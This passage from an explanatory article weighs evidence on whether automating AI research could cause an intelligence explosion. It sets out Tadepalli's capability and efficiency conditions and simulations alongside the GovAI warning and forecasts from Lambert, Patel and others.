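In October, Tadepalli separated two kinds of progress that most models combine. Researchers usually assume that enough weaker researchers can replace a better one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead models research as many different tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of the others can't make up for neglecting one.

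An explosion then has two requirements. AI must take over more of the tasks, which Tadepalli calls *capability*. It must also do more work per chip on the tasks it already has, which Tadepalli calls *efficiency*. (Doing the same task better counts as efficiency here, which is not how most people use the word.)

Efficiency alone is not enough because the work that only people can do limits the pace of research. The table shows the most research possible with the same number of people if AI does its share of the tasks instantly and at no cost, while people concentrate on the rest. It uses Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can substitute for another.

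| Share of tasks AI can do | Most research possible, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times |
| 75% | 35 times |
| 90% | about 370 times |
| 99% | about 130,000 times |

If AI never automates more than half of research tasks, research can never go more than six times as fast, however efficient the AI becomes. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, progress eventually slows.

Greater capability alone isn't enough because the chips can do only so much work. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 10,000. If its AI learns to do more kinds of task, the company can use that labour where it is most needed, but its total labour never exceeds that of 11,000 researchers. With a fixed workforce and ever harder problems, progress again slows. More efficient models are like population growth, since they let the same chips do the work of more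 researchers.

Tadepalli gives each requirement its own version of *r*, and both must exceed one. For efficiency, the calculation is the familiar division of growth rates. AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold:

*0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07*

These are continuous growth rates, so 0.69 would mean doubling every year. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two needed to keep progress from slowing.

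Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of AI research tasks, because nobody has a complete list of them. METR's time horizons show how quickly models are moving on to longer tasks, and the time people took on 96 of METR's test tasks suggests how much of the work lies in long ones. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to growth in compute, which would stop in a software intelligence explosion. This gives a value of 3.45 for capability. Each doubling of research cuts the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit in the table about elevenfold.

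This makes the capability condition look safe, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and Tadepalli's extrapolation to longer tasks depends on those 15. The method also assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. A researcher may need only an hour to decide which of two projects to pursue, but present models might do this badly even when they can handle a week of programming. If models still can't do some short tasks, longer time horizons won't fix that. Naam's finding about real work also matters here, although time horizons would have to grow about three and a half times more slowly, doubling roughly every 15 months, before the estimate fell to one.

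The efficiency condition is much closer to failing, and whether it holds depends on how one measures efficiency. Tadepalli averages four estimates, giving half the weight to the fall in the computation needed to run models at a fixed level of performance. The last column shows what each estimate would imply by itself.

| What the estimate measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | *r* for efficiency |
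|---|---|---|
| Running open models at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Training language models | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Language model improvements that work at any scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

The last row comes from Gundlach and colleagues, and is the most relevant if a fixed stock of chips means training runs of a fixed size. Tadepalli prefers the first row because running costs decide how many AI researchers a company can have. Both choices are reasonable, but they lead to opposite conclusions. The conclusion depends almost as much on how research is defined. Counting growth in compute for experiments as well as growth in staff lowers the average in Tadepalli's calculation from 1.07 to 0.8.

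### Half of the simulations

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, drawing all the inputs at random from plausible ranges each time. Ninety-five per cent of the results for efficiency lay between 0.45 and 2.52, and for capability between 0.60 and 8.22. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations, which led to an explosion. Only efficiency fell short in 37 per cent, only capability in 7 per cent, and both in the remaining 7 per cent.

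The 49 per cent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, and wider or narrower ranges would change it. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The data are noisy and mostly describe AI development before AI did much of the work. The model also leaves out the need for compute to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion, and AI with better research judgement than any person, which could cause one. No one knows how far these omissions cancel out.

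A more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

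Tadepalli's borderline result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is too weak now. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a slightly better model helps today, when people still do much of the work, which limits AI's contribution. Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run if AI keeps taking over tasks at the recent rate. The loop could be well below the threshold in 2026 and pass it later, once few tasks are left for people, or it could stay below the threshold if progress slows before then. Tadepalli's condition does not indicate how long the change would take.

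### The September warning

In a warning published by GovAI on 28 September 2026, Alan Chan and many co-authors write that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

Chan and colleagues base their case largely on how much automation could enlarge the research workforce. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, but a company can run many copies of its AI systems at once, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Better systems would then enlarge this workforce further. Chan and colleagues say that "preliminary evidence" suggests this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and the bottlenecks created by tasks that are hard to automate.

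Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that in one of the pioneers' scenarios, a year's worth of advances arrives within weeks. If that means four weeks, progress would be 13 times as fast as now. By Davidson's formula for labour and compute, 900 times as much labour with the same chips would be enough to reach that speed if ρ is −0.1, but no amount would be enough if ρ is −0.5. The scenario is therefore possible only if a shortage of chips limits research fairly mildly.

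Olson adds that the authors call an explosion far from certain. They say limited compute, work that resists automation, diminishing returns and long training runs could prevent it. Their warning therefore claims only that an explosion is likely enough to prepare for, which is a weaker claim about feasibility than the headlines suggested. The results from Cunningham and colleagues and from Tadepalli are compatible with it.

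Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that alarm inside the leading companies is good evidence. In *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026), he argues that the competitive culture around these companies amplifies every concern, and notes that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. This is a fair reason to discount the alarm there, but it doesn't address the measurements. In an earlier article, *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), he accepted that self-improvement was real and expected at least a year of rapid progress from better coding tools, but denied that self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff.

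### Forecasts

In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert put the chance at 20 per cent, while superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, put it at 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark estimated a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Clark's forecast is about automation, which could happen without progress accelerating for long.

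Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects this to lead to so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

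Much of the argument comes from mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the field's most famous, in 88 hours. Toby Ord had objected that AI was automating proofs without showing that it could ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method works. A system that works without rest and combines ideas from many fields could therefore be more useful in AI research than in mathematics. As an example, Patel cites the researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas that were already known.

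This is good evidence that AI will take over more research tasks. It supports Tadepalli's capability condition, which already looked like the more likely of the two to hold. It is much weaker evidence about efficiency or chips. A computer can check a proof with little computation, while a test of a new training method may need thousands of chips for days, and a success on a small model may not carry over to a large one.

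Patel does not think current models can do most jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (24 November 2026), Patel still held that they lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. The forecast for 2030 therefore assumes that automated AI research will supply these abilities, turning narrow progress into broad progress.

Mowshowitz expects an even shorter wait if current trends continue. He writes that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full automation of AI research less than a year away. Naam doesn't expect a sudden explosion "anytime soon", though he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.
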